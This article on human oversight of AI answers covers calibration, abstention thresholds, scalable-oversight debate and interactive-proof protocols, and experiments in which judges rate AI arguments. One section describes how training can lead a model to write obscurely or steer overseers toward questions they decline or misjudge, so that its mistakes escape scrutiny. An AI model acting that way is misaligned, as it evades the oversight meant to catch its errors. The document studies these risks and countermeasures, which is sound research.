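# Calibration and abstention in human oversight of AI answers

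## Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Abstention means declining to give a verdict. Both matter in the oversight of artificial intelligence because people now check AI answers that they could not have produced and often cannot prove right or wrong. OpenAI released many such answers on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model and mentions a protocol for revising the papers, so the company presumably expected to revise some.

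The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, which came from roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed to the model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42%. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* quotes a warning in OpenAI's documentation that some of the others could have problems.

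On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. The error broke an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Accounts differ on who caught the mistakes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit did, while Infobae credits experts.

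Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that have no Lean version. His estimate is sensible for the results as a whole, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular manuscript is wrong. Knowing that a manuscript has a Lean version does help, though less than one might hope. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined an earlier OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but because it doesn't match the paper, the fact that it ran doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct.

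Reading the papers doesn't always settle matters either. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. He was judging the writing, and the proof might still be correct. The article's author also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and its reply included the phrase "a serious hallucination". Readers can't use that reply without knowing how often ChatGPT is right when it gives such answers.

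### What an overseer can hand back

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's answer is correct or acceptable. The overseer can return a verdict ("correct" or "wrong"), a probability ("70% likely to be correct"), or neither. A probability implies both a verdict and a confidence in it. An overseer who says 70% is in effect voting "correct" with 70% confidence, and one who says 20% is voting "wrong" with 80% confidence. A verdict alone doesn't reveal the probability, because "correct" could mean 51% or 99%.

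An overseer can abstain by saying "I don't know", marking a case "unsure", or passing it to someone else. A committee of five physicists was in roughly this position in autumn 2026, after OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence, in the mathematical sense, of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that the committee told the public only that it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

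Answering "50%" differs from abstaining. A 50% answer still counts toward the overseer's average score, usually with a penalty. An abstention isn't scored, and the case goes to another person or stays undecided.

Oversight is mainly supposed to prevent false acceptances, in which the overseer passes a wrong AI answer as correct. Deference can produce many of them. An overseer defers when they adopt the AI's answer because it is the AI's, without an independent reason. Deference is hard to spot from outside when the AI is usually right, because an overseer who defers and one who checks carefully will give mostly the same verdicts.

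### Testing oversight on questions with known answers

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Testing whether such a method works requires knowing which verdicts were right, and in the cases people worry about, nobody knows. For example, if a mathematician accepts one of the unverified OpenAI proofs with 90% confidence, no one can yet tell whether she was right.

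Researchers get around this by choosing questions that experts can answer and the participants can't. They might give a graduate chemistry question to people who never studied chemistry, or ask about a long story that the AI system has in full but the participants cannot read. The AI system's advantage over the participants then stands in for the one a future system might have over everyone, and researchers can score every verdict against the experts' answer. The design is called "sandwiching" when the AI system's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'.

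First Proof, a mathematics challenge from early 2026, tests AI systems on ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians. At least two had stayed open for years before the setters solved them. OpenAI ran a model on all ten and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". A known solution isn't enough to mark a long argument that may take a different route. This is a good practical reason for oversight experiments to use multiple-choice or short-answer questions.

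The stand-in is imperfect because a layperson stuck on a chemistry question may not behave much like an expert stuck on a proof that no one understands. The expert at least knows what a gap in a proof looks like. Answer keys also contain mistakes. And AI errors on questions with known answers could be easier or harder to catch than errors at the edge of human knowledge, and this experimental design can't show which.

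Many of these experiments give the overseer some help from the AI side. In debate, two AI systems or two people argue for opposing answers before the overseer, who is called the judge. The hope is that each debater will expose the weak points in the other's case, so that the judge can correctly answer a question that he or she could not have answered alone. In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer, which the experimenters may have assigned and which may be wrong. In open consultancy, the adviser picks the answer it favours.

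### Calibrated, and unable to find a single error

Suppose an overseer gives 50 verdicts at 80% confidence. If 40 of them are right, she is calibrated at that level. If only 30 are right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates their correct verdicts from their wrong ones, regardless of their average confidence. A standard measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If someone gives three correct verdicts, at 90%, 80% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones, at 70% and 50%, the correct verdict has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when the separation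 is perfect.

An overseer can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right, and an overseer, Ana, gives every answer a 75% chance of being correct. Ana is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 75% of the answers she rates at 75% are correct. But she gives right and wrong answers the same rating, so her discrimination is 0.5 and she passes all 25 wrong answers. She could have given the same ratings without reading any of the answers if someone had told her the model's track record. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that an overseer is checking anything.

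Ben looks at the same 100 answers. He says "90%" about 50 of them, of which 45 are right, and "60%" about the other 50, of which 30 are right. He is exactly as well calibrated as Ana, but his numbers also help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and his discrimination is 0.70.

Cleo says "60%" about every answer that is right and "55%" about every answer that is wrong. Her discrimination is perfect because her confidence separates all the right answers from the wrong ones, but her calibration is terrible because those numbers should be 100% and 0%. She is still the best of the three to hire. Once someone used a set of test questions to find the cutoff between her two confidence levels, her verdicts would be flawless. This wouldn't work for Ana, because her confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

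Real data are messier than this, partly because each participant gives few verdicts. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 20 verdicts at 80% confidence will get 16 right on average, but could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 right by chance. Researchers therefore tend to pool many people's verdicts, which can hide individual miscalibration. If one person is right 95% of the time when saying "80%" and another only 65% of the time, their pooled verdicts look perfectly calibrated.

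### Brier score and expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes calibration in one number. The experimenter groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its group. Suppose an overseer gives 60 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right (80%), and 40 verdicts at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right (65%). The gaps are 10 points and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The overseer is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the gaps don't cancel because the ECE counts only their size.

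ECE depends on how the experimenter draws the groups. For the same answers, Cleo's ECE is about 44 points if her "60%" and "55%" are in separate groups and about 16 if they are in one group.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. If an overseer says there is an 80% chance that an answer is correct, the score for that answer is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it is correct and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. Over ten such answers, eight of them correct, the average is 0.16. Exaggerating confidence makes the score worse. If the overseer had said "95%" about the same ten answers, the average would have been about 0.18.

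Brier scores come in two forms. The one above uses a single probability per question. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so on a two-way question it includes the probabilities of both "correct" and "wrong", and every score is exactly twice as large. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 in the first form and 0.5 in the second. A score of 0.30 is therefore worse than a constant 50% guess in the first form but much better than one in the second. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, so a reader has to check which formula each paper used.

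In the single-probability form, the three imaginary overseers compare as follows.

| Overseer | Stated probabilities | ECE | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% for everything | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| Ben | 90% or 60% | 0 points | 0.70 | 0.165 |
| Cleo | 60% if right, 55% if wrong | 44 points | 1.00 | 0.196 |

Cleo, who can tell every right answer from every wrong one, gets a slightly worse Brier score than Ana, who can't tell any. This happens because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. When the groups consist of identical stated probabilities, it splits exactly into

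Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + p(1 − p).

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct answers in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, p, so it grows as the overseer gets better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The last term depends only on how often the model is right. For Ana the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.1875. For Ben it is 0 − 0.0225 + 0.1875. Cleo has the largest resolution possible here, 0.1875, but a miscalibration of 0.1956 more than cancels it.

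The last term also complicates comparisons between experiments. If Ana oversees a model that is right 95% of the time and says "95%" about every answer, her Brier score drops to 0.0475, even though she has learned nothing new about any answer. A low Brier score can simply mean that the AI system was good, so a fair comparison needs to measure the overseer against someone who knows only the system's average accuracy.

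### Coverage and selective accuracy

When overseers are allowed to abstain, two figures must replace plain accuracy as the measure of their performance. Coverage is the share of cases on which they give a verdict, and selective accuracy is their accuracy on those cases.

If Ben abstains whenever he would have said "60%", his coverage is 50%, his selective accuracy is 90%, and his false acceptances fall from 25 to 5. Ana has no low-confidence cases to set aside. If she skips half the answers at random, she can expect 12 or 13 false acceptances in the rest, and her selective accuracy stays at about 75%. If Cleo abstains at "55%", she reaches a selective accuracy of 100% at a coverage of 75%. The confidence level below which an overseer should abstain depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with passing the case on.

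Selective accuracy and coverage each mean little without the other. An overseer who judges only one easy answer in a hundred and gets it right has a selective accuracy of 100% but a coverage of 1%. A mathematician who accepted only the OpenAI results that have a Lean version would have a coverage of about 42% and, most likely, a high selective accuracy, but someone would still have to read more than half of the results. The answers an overseer leaves unjudged also tend to be wrong more often than average. The half that Ben set aside contains 20 of the model's 25 errors, so whoever takes it over faces an error rate of 40%, compared with 25% in Ben's original pile.

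## When declining to judge helps oversight, in theory

An overseer who may abstain needs a rule for when to do so. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best such rule, now called Chow's rule, for machines that sort inputs into classes and may refuse the doubtful ones. It applies equally well to people, because it depends only on how likely a verdict is to be right and on what each outcome is worth.

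### The threshold

Suppose an overseer earns 1 point for a right verdict, loses c points for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. If her verdict has probability p of being right, giving it earns her on average

p − (1 − p)c

points. This beats declining when it is above 0, which happens when

p > c/(1 + c).

If the penalty for a wrong verdict equals the reward for a right one (c = 1), the threshold is 50%, so on a yes-or-no question she should always say which way she leans. If the penalty is three times the reward (c = 3), she should give a verdict only when she is more than 75% sure.

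Suppose c = 3 and an overseer, Dana, reviews 100 answers. Sixty seem clear to her, and she judges 54 of those correctly (90%). The other 40 seem unclear, and she would judge 24 of them correctly (60%). If she judges everything, she gets 78 right and 22 wrong and scores 78 − 3 × 22 = 12. If she declines the unclear cases, she scores 54 − 3 × 6 = 36. She loses an average of 0.6 points on each unclear case she judges, so judging all 40 loses 24 of the 36 points she earned on the clear ones.

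The best policy changes with the cost of a mistake.

| Cost of a wrong verdict (c) | Threshold | Judge all 100 | Decline the unclear 40 | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56 | 48 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −120 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 95% | −362 | −66 | 0 |

Declining only the unclear cases is the best choice when c is between 1.5 and 9. Below 1.5, Dana should judge those cases too, because being right 60% of the time is good enough. Above 9, even her clear cases are too risky, and she should judge nothing.

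Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applied this scoring to the 2024 results of eight AI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The top scorer at c = 1, OpenAI's o1-preview, had answered 42.7% correctly and 48.1% wrongly, for a score of −5.4 per hundred questions. A program that declined every question would have scored zero, beating all eight models. Ravikumar therefore wants abstention rates published next to scores, which seems just as sensible for human overseers.

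Declining usually has a downside, because either someone else has to take the case or the answer goes unjudged. If declining loses d points, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 3, Dana should decline her unclear cases only if she loses less than 0.6 points for each one she declines.

One kind of wrong verdict may also do more harm than the other. Suppose an overseer loses 9 points for passing a wrong answer and 1 point for failing a correct one. She should then pass an answer only if she is more than 90% sure it is correct, fail it if she thinks it is more likely wrong than right, and decline to judge if her confidence is between 50% and 90%.

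### What discrimination and calibration each contribute

Dana gains from declining because she is right more often on the cases that seem clear to her. If she were right 78% of the time whether or not a case seemed clear, declining 40 cases would leave her with 46.8 right verdicts and 13.2 wrong ones on average, for a score of 7.2. She would get 12 by judging everything, because the other 40 verdicts would add 4.8 points on average.

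Like Ana, she could still be perfectly calibrated by saying "78%" about every case. Calibration would then let her choose correctly between judging every case and judging none, but she couldn't do better than that. She should judge every case at c = 3, where the threshold is 75%, and none at c = 4, where it is 80%.

If Dana regains her discrimination but is poorly calibrated, she might feel 80% sure of the unclear cases while still being right on 60% of them. Since 80% is above the threshold, she declines nothing and her score stays at 12. Underconfidence can lower her score even more. If she felt only 70% sure of her clear cases and 50% sure of the rest, she would decline everything and score 0.

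Calibration matters here only near the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule doesn't require the exact probability, only which side of the cutoff it falls on, so expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading. Suppose Dana says "76%" about her clear cases and "51%" about her unclear ones. Her ECE is 12 points, but she declines exactly the right cases and scores 36. If she says "90%" and "80%" instead, her ECE falls to 8 points, but her score falls to 12.

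As with Cleo, an employer can correct some miscalibration with a cutoff based on test questions. If Dana feels 90% sure of clear cases and 80% sure of unclear ones, her employer can tell her to decline whenever she feels less than 85% sure. So discrimination limits how much an overseer can gain by abstaining, and miscalibration makes her miss some of that gain until someone corrects it.

A single cutoff may not be enough. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) note in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. When a classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, it accepts some inputs it should refuse and refuses others it should accept. They propose a separate threshold for each class. An overseer who is overconfident when passing answers, but not when failing them,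 could likewise use a stricter cutoff for passing.

Fumera and his co-authors tested separate thresholds on 10,944 pixels from aerial and radar images of English farmland, which two classifiers sorted into five land types such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at refusal rates of up to 20%, though I wouldn't put much weight on that result.

The researchers tuned the thresholds on the same pixels they used to measure accuracy, and five adjustable thresholds can always fit a given set of pixels at least as well as one.

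A cutoff tuned on test questions also works only if the real cases resemble them. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a machine to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the input is of a familiar kind but the evidence is mixed. In novelty rejection, the input is unlike anything in the training data, so the machine's confidence may mean little. Dana's 85% cutoff deals with ambiguity. If she gets a kind of proof she has never seen, she may feel 95% sure for bad reasons, and the cutoff won't make her abstain.

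### Training on the verdicts that remain

Developers also use verdicts to train models, by rewarding the answers that overseers pass. A false acceptance rewards the model for a mistake and makes similar mistakes more likely. Declining to judge produces no label, so it doesn't reward the mistake. If Dana judges all 100 answers, the developer gets 100 labels, of which 22 are wrong. If she declines the 40 unclear cases, 6 of the remaining 60 labels are wrong, so the error rate falls from 22% to 10%.

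The drawback is that the 40 missing labels are all from cases she found hard. The model gets no feedback on those, and its training set is skewed towards easy ones. How much this matters depends on whether a model trained on easy questions also improves on hard ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that it often does. They gave language models either easy or hard examples, tested them on hard questions, and calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones supplied:

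(score after easy examples − score with no examples) / (score after hard examples − score with no examples).

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples gave 80% of the improvement that the hard ones did. In the main experiments, on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. It fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade science examples gave 74% of the improvement and third-grade examples gave 57%.

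In another experiment, Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, making errors twice as common among the hard examples as among the easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data. Dana's labels would be wrong 10% of the time on clear cases and 40% of the time on unclear ones, so a model might do better on hard questions if she abstained on the unclear ones.

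That conclusion has limits. The models saw at most a few hundred examples, and Hase and colleagues think these drew out knowledge the models already had, which easy examples can't do when a model lacks the knowledge. The researchers also needed hard questions with reliable labels to run the test, and they warn that the results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where people can hardly produce reliable labels. A sensible overseer would decline to judge most often on such questions.

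*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reached a gloomier conclusion. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from the past results of thousands of language models, and divided each of six datasets into ten groups from easiest to hardest. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the difficulty gap between the training and test questions widened, and some models ended up worse than before training.

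The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mainly used human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues used difficulty for models, which they found had little relation to most human measures. Overseers decline cases that are hard for people, so abstention would produce a split closer to the one Hase and colleagues used. Neither study tested abstention directly by removing cases that a human judge was unsure of.

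The training method may explain part of the difference too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen models on 802 simpler task instances and tested them on more complex ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the more complex tasks, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, where verdicts often serve as rewards, although the experiment didn't involve human verdicts.

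Hard examples are still worth having when their labels are good. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models that learned from a teacher model on only very easy or only very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than models trained on a broad mixture. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports a larger effect in translating specialist terms. With the same amount of data, accuracy on the terms was 78.7% after training on only easy examples and 89.9% after training on only hard ones. A training set with a quarter hard examples achieved 71% of that gain.

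If something similar holds for overseers' verdicts, a developer wouldn't need all 40 of Dana's missing labels. Paying experts to supply 15 or 20 of them would make hard cases 20% to 25% of the training set and might recover much of the benefit. This is a guess based on one translation task, but testing it would cost little.

### Errors in unknown places

Dana's example assumes that someone knows how often she is wrong. Researchers who study debate mathematically have to make an assumption about this. In their models, a claim breaks down into an enormous tree of smaller questions. A person could answer any question at the bottom of the tree but doesn't have time to answer them all, so the debaters lead the person to the few that matter.

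In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving considers a person who is consistently wrong about some of these questions, so asking again doesn't help. He assumes that the person errs on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. He adds that there may be other errors whose locations we know, and hopes other methods can handle them.

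In his proposed protocol, one debater, Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the person's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the distribution. Alice can win only if her argument survives the replacements. If her case rests on a single answer, Bob can usually replace it and win. If many answers support her case independently, Bob may not be able to replace enough of them without exceeding ε.

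Irving suggests enforcing Bob's allowance by keeping a frozen copy of him, sampling questions from the distribution, and asking the copy which answers it would replace. This works only if the experimenters know the distribution.

By abstaining, a judge can mark where many of her errors would have been. When Dana judges all 100 questions, her 22 errors could be anywhere. When she declines the 40 unclear ones, 16 of those errors would have been among them, and all 40 can be treated as unanswered in the debate. The 6 errors still hidden among her verdicts are 6% of all questions, down from 22%, or 10% of the 60 she judges. Bob therefore needs a smaller allowance, and arguments that would have failed before may now survive.

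The drawback is that Alice can no longer rely on any of the 40 marked questions, including the 24 that Dana would have answered correctly. Declining is worthwhile only if Dana's doubts are informative. If she were equally accurate in both groups, declining 40 questions would leave her wrong on 22% of the rest, as before. Experiments are needed to show whether real people's doubts are informative enough.

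Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions that experiments can verify, but many of the questions we would want the person to answer have no ground truth to compare the answers with. Dai also doubted that a small ε protects enough. His example is a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could replace every relevant answer and stay within his allowance.

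Irving gave two replies to the question about ε. Sometimes a team with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and comparing the person's answers with the team's gives some idea of ε if the distribution is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

The first reply is good where it applies. Suppose a panel of experts rechecks 100 of Dana's verdicts, chosen at random, and finds no errors. Her error rate on such questions is then probably below 3%, because at 3% or more, a sample of 100 would be error-free less than 5% of the time. But this relies on the panel being right, and Dai was asking about questions on which no panel can be trusted. The second reply sets ε to the error rate developers can tolerate, which might be far below a person's true error rate.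 Dai's objection therefore stands for the hardest questions.

Checking whether a judge abstains well also requires knowing some of the answers. Without them, we can count how many cases Dana declined, but we can't confirm that she is right on 90% of the cases she calls clear.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation can push their errors in a predictable direction. If Dana's accuracy drops after six hours of work, for example, her employer could mark her late verdicts as doubtful even when she feels sure of them. Manipulation is harder to handle because its victims usually don't know it is happening.

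### Checks with known failure rates

Another approach relies less on a person's overall judgment and more on small checks whose failure rates can be bounded. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The prover is an AI system and the verifier is a person. The AI makes a claim, the person picks something to check, and the AI supplies the details needed. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

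A false claim can get through a check in two ways. The check may miss the problem even when the person does it properly, which happens with probability at most q. Or the person may do the check wrongly. Let h be the lowest probability with which the person does it correctly. A false claim is sure to fail only when the person does the check correctly and the check exposes the problem, so it passes with probability at most

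1 − h(1 − q).

This assumes the worst case, in which a botched check always passes. Multiplying the figure across rounds gives the highest possible chance that a false claim passes them all. If the person accepts only when this product is 5% or less, they have at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the AI system says. The rounds don't need to be independent, as long as the bounds hold after every possible conversation.

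More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. In each round, the AI system has to supply adequate details and the person has to do the check correctly. If the AI system supplies adequate details with probability at least a, and the person then checks them correctly with probability at least h, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (ah)ⁿ.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a conference schedule. An AI system claims that the schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer can verify this by checking 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. She picks one at random each round. If exactly one requirement fails, a correct check misses it 99% of the time, so q = 0.99. If she does each check correctly 90% of the time, a bad schedule passes a round with probability up to 0.991. After 20 passed checks, the product is still about 83%,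 and she would need 332 to get it down to 5%.

Some checks are much more powerful. Suppose an AI system gives C as the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. To check this without redoing the multiplication, a person can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with five such checks, a person who does each one correctly about 99% of the time will accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time.

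Redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort would be an exact check, but the person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time. The bound on false acceptance is therefore 6.2%, above the 5% target. The comparison depends heavily on these assumed figures. Halving the assumed mental load of the full multiplication makes it meet the target too.

This protocol includes a form of abstention, though not under that name. If the person runs out of rounds before collecting enough evidence, the protocol rejects the claim. Zhang and colleagues make clear that such a rejection doesn't show the claim is false. Anyone who uses these verdicts for training should separate unfinished reviews from failed ones, because treating them alike would punish the model for true claims that were merely slow to check.

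The approach avoids part of Dai's objection. Nobody can measure how often a person is right about unsolved problems, but researchers can measure how often she compares two schedule entries correctly, because they know the right answer. But an average isn't enough, because the bound on h has to hold whatever the AI system does, including when it presents accurate information in a way that makes the check harder. No one has yet measured such bounds for people. The approach also requires claims that are definitely true or false and that break down into suitable checks, which excludes much of what overseers judge.

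Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second AI model took the person's place. The simulations used free-form questioning without the prescribed checks, so they don't test the guarantees, but they show that acceptance can stop being a sign of a correct answer when questions get harder. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers it accepted without any revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted 32% of the answers that were initially wrong and 25% of those that were initially right.

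### Steering towards questions that overseers decline

A model that takes part in the conversation can influence which questions the overseer faces. Irving distinguishes the questions people ordinarily get from the questions trained debaters put to them. Someone who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the debaters' questions if the debaters have learned to steer towards that 1%. Similarly, an overseer who declines to judge 5% of ordinary cases might decline half of the cases a trained model shows her.

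Training can teach a model to write obscurely without anyone intending it. Suppose a model gets +1 when the overseer passes its answer, −1 when she fails it and 0 when she declines to judge it. If she catches 90% of plainly written wrong answers and passes the rest, each earns −0.8 on average. If the same answers are written so obscurely that she declines to judge them, they earn 0. The model therefore scores better by writing obscurely whenever it is likely to be wrong.

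Leaving declined answers out of the training data weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. As training makes plainly written mistakes rarer, other kinds of answer become more common, including obscurely written mistakes. The developer could instead subtract 0.8 points for every declined answer, so that obscurity no longer benefits the model. But that would also penalize correct answers to questions that really are hard to judge, and the model might learn to avoid those questions or oversimplify them.

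Random checks are a partial defence. Zhang and colleagues let the person follow up whatever seems suspicious in some rounds, but reserve a fixed share of rounds for checks drawn at random from a complete list. The AI system can't steer the random checks, so the guarantee still holds, but the review takes longer. If the organizer drew only half of her checks at random, and the others caught nothing, she would need 665 passed checks instead of 332.

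In ordinary oversight, a developer could keep a fixed set of questions that the model had no part in choosing, and compare how often overseers decline to judge those questions with how often they decline to judge others. The developer wouldn't need to know which answers are wrong. If Dana's coverage falls from 60% to 40% during training while the subject matter stays the same, the developer has reason to suspect steering. Steering towards questions she confidently gets wrong would be much harder to notice, because her coverage wouldn't fall.

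## Experiments in which judges of AI arguments state a probability

Researchers can test whether people's doubts are informative by giving them arguments about a question they can't settle themselves and asking how likely each answer is to be correct.

### What the judges could see

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. For each question, they chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Most people got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone with unlimited time got them right. The 19 participants, who took turns as judges and advisers, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

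The advisers could read the whole story. The judge saw their arguments and the short passages they quoted. In debates between people, these passages made up 3.5% of the story on average. In a consultancy, one adviser defended an answer that the researchers had picked at random. The advisers were people in 250 sessions and GPT-4 in the other 163.

After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The final score was

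log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of rounds. Saying "50%" scores −1 before the charge for rounds. Going from 90% to 99% earns an extra 0.14 points if the judge is right and loses 3.3 if she is wrong, so it pays only if she is right more than 96% of the time. To get the best average score, she should report exactly what she believes. The only reward was a place on a leaderboard, because the researchers paid by the hour whatever the score.

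In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions from the same dataset but had AI systems do all the arguing. They trained 30 paid judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. In the main test, these 21 gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words, and software marked which quotations really came from the story. Judges could state any confidence from 5% to 95%.

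Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had opinions, COVID-19. They used 121 claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 American judges held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. GPT-4o argued for three rounds and cited sources, but the judges couldn't read the scientific articles that settled each claim. Before and after the arguments, the judges gave a verdict of "true" or "false" and a confidence from 0 to 100. Rahman and colleagues mention no reward for well-calibrated confidence.

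### Debate usually produced better verdicts

In all three experiments, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in at least one comparison. Accuracy was 84% against 74% when people argued about the stories, 88% against 78% when GPT-4 Turbo did, and 70% against 60% for the COVID-19 claims. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who answered without hearing any arguments got 60% right. The exception was GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment, where judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

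In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran timed reading-comprehension tests with human debaters. According to the titles of their two papers, which Khan and colleagues cite, neither one nor two turns of debate helped people answer hard questions. These results concern accuracy and don't show how debate affected calibration, because arguments can make people more or less sure of wrong answers without changing the number of right ones.

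Debate probably helps because one side has a reason to produce the evidence that the other leaves out. Khan and colleagues read all the wrong verdicts and found that in 74% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. When a consultant quotes nothing that contradicts his case, the judge can't tell whether such evidence exists. In debates, the usual problem was that the honest side had picked poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts.

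### How well confidence matched accuracy

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the ECE of the final verdicts was 0.11 in debates between people, 0.16 in debates between AI systems, and 0.17 in both kinds of consultancy. Small samples inflate the ECE, but the difference between 154 debates between people and 96 consultancies with a person has only a minor effect. If perfectly calibrated judges spread their verdicts evenly between 50% and 100%, chance alone would give them an ECE of about 0.06 in 154 verdicts and 0.07 in 96.

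Judges who claimed 90% to 100% confidence were overconfident in every setting. In debates between people, those who said 95% or more were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, judges were underconfident in debates between people and overconfident in consultancies with a person. The calibration curves include the probabilities that judges stated after every round, so a long session counts several times.

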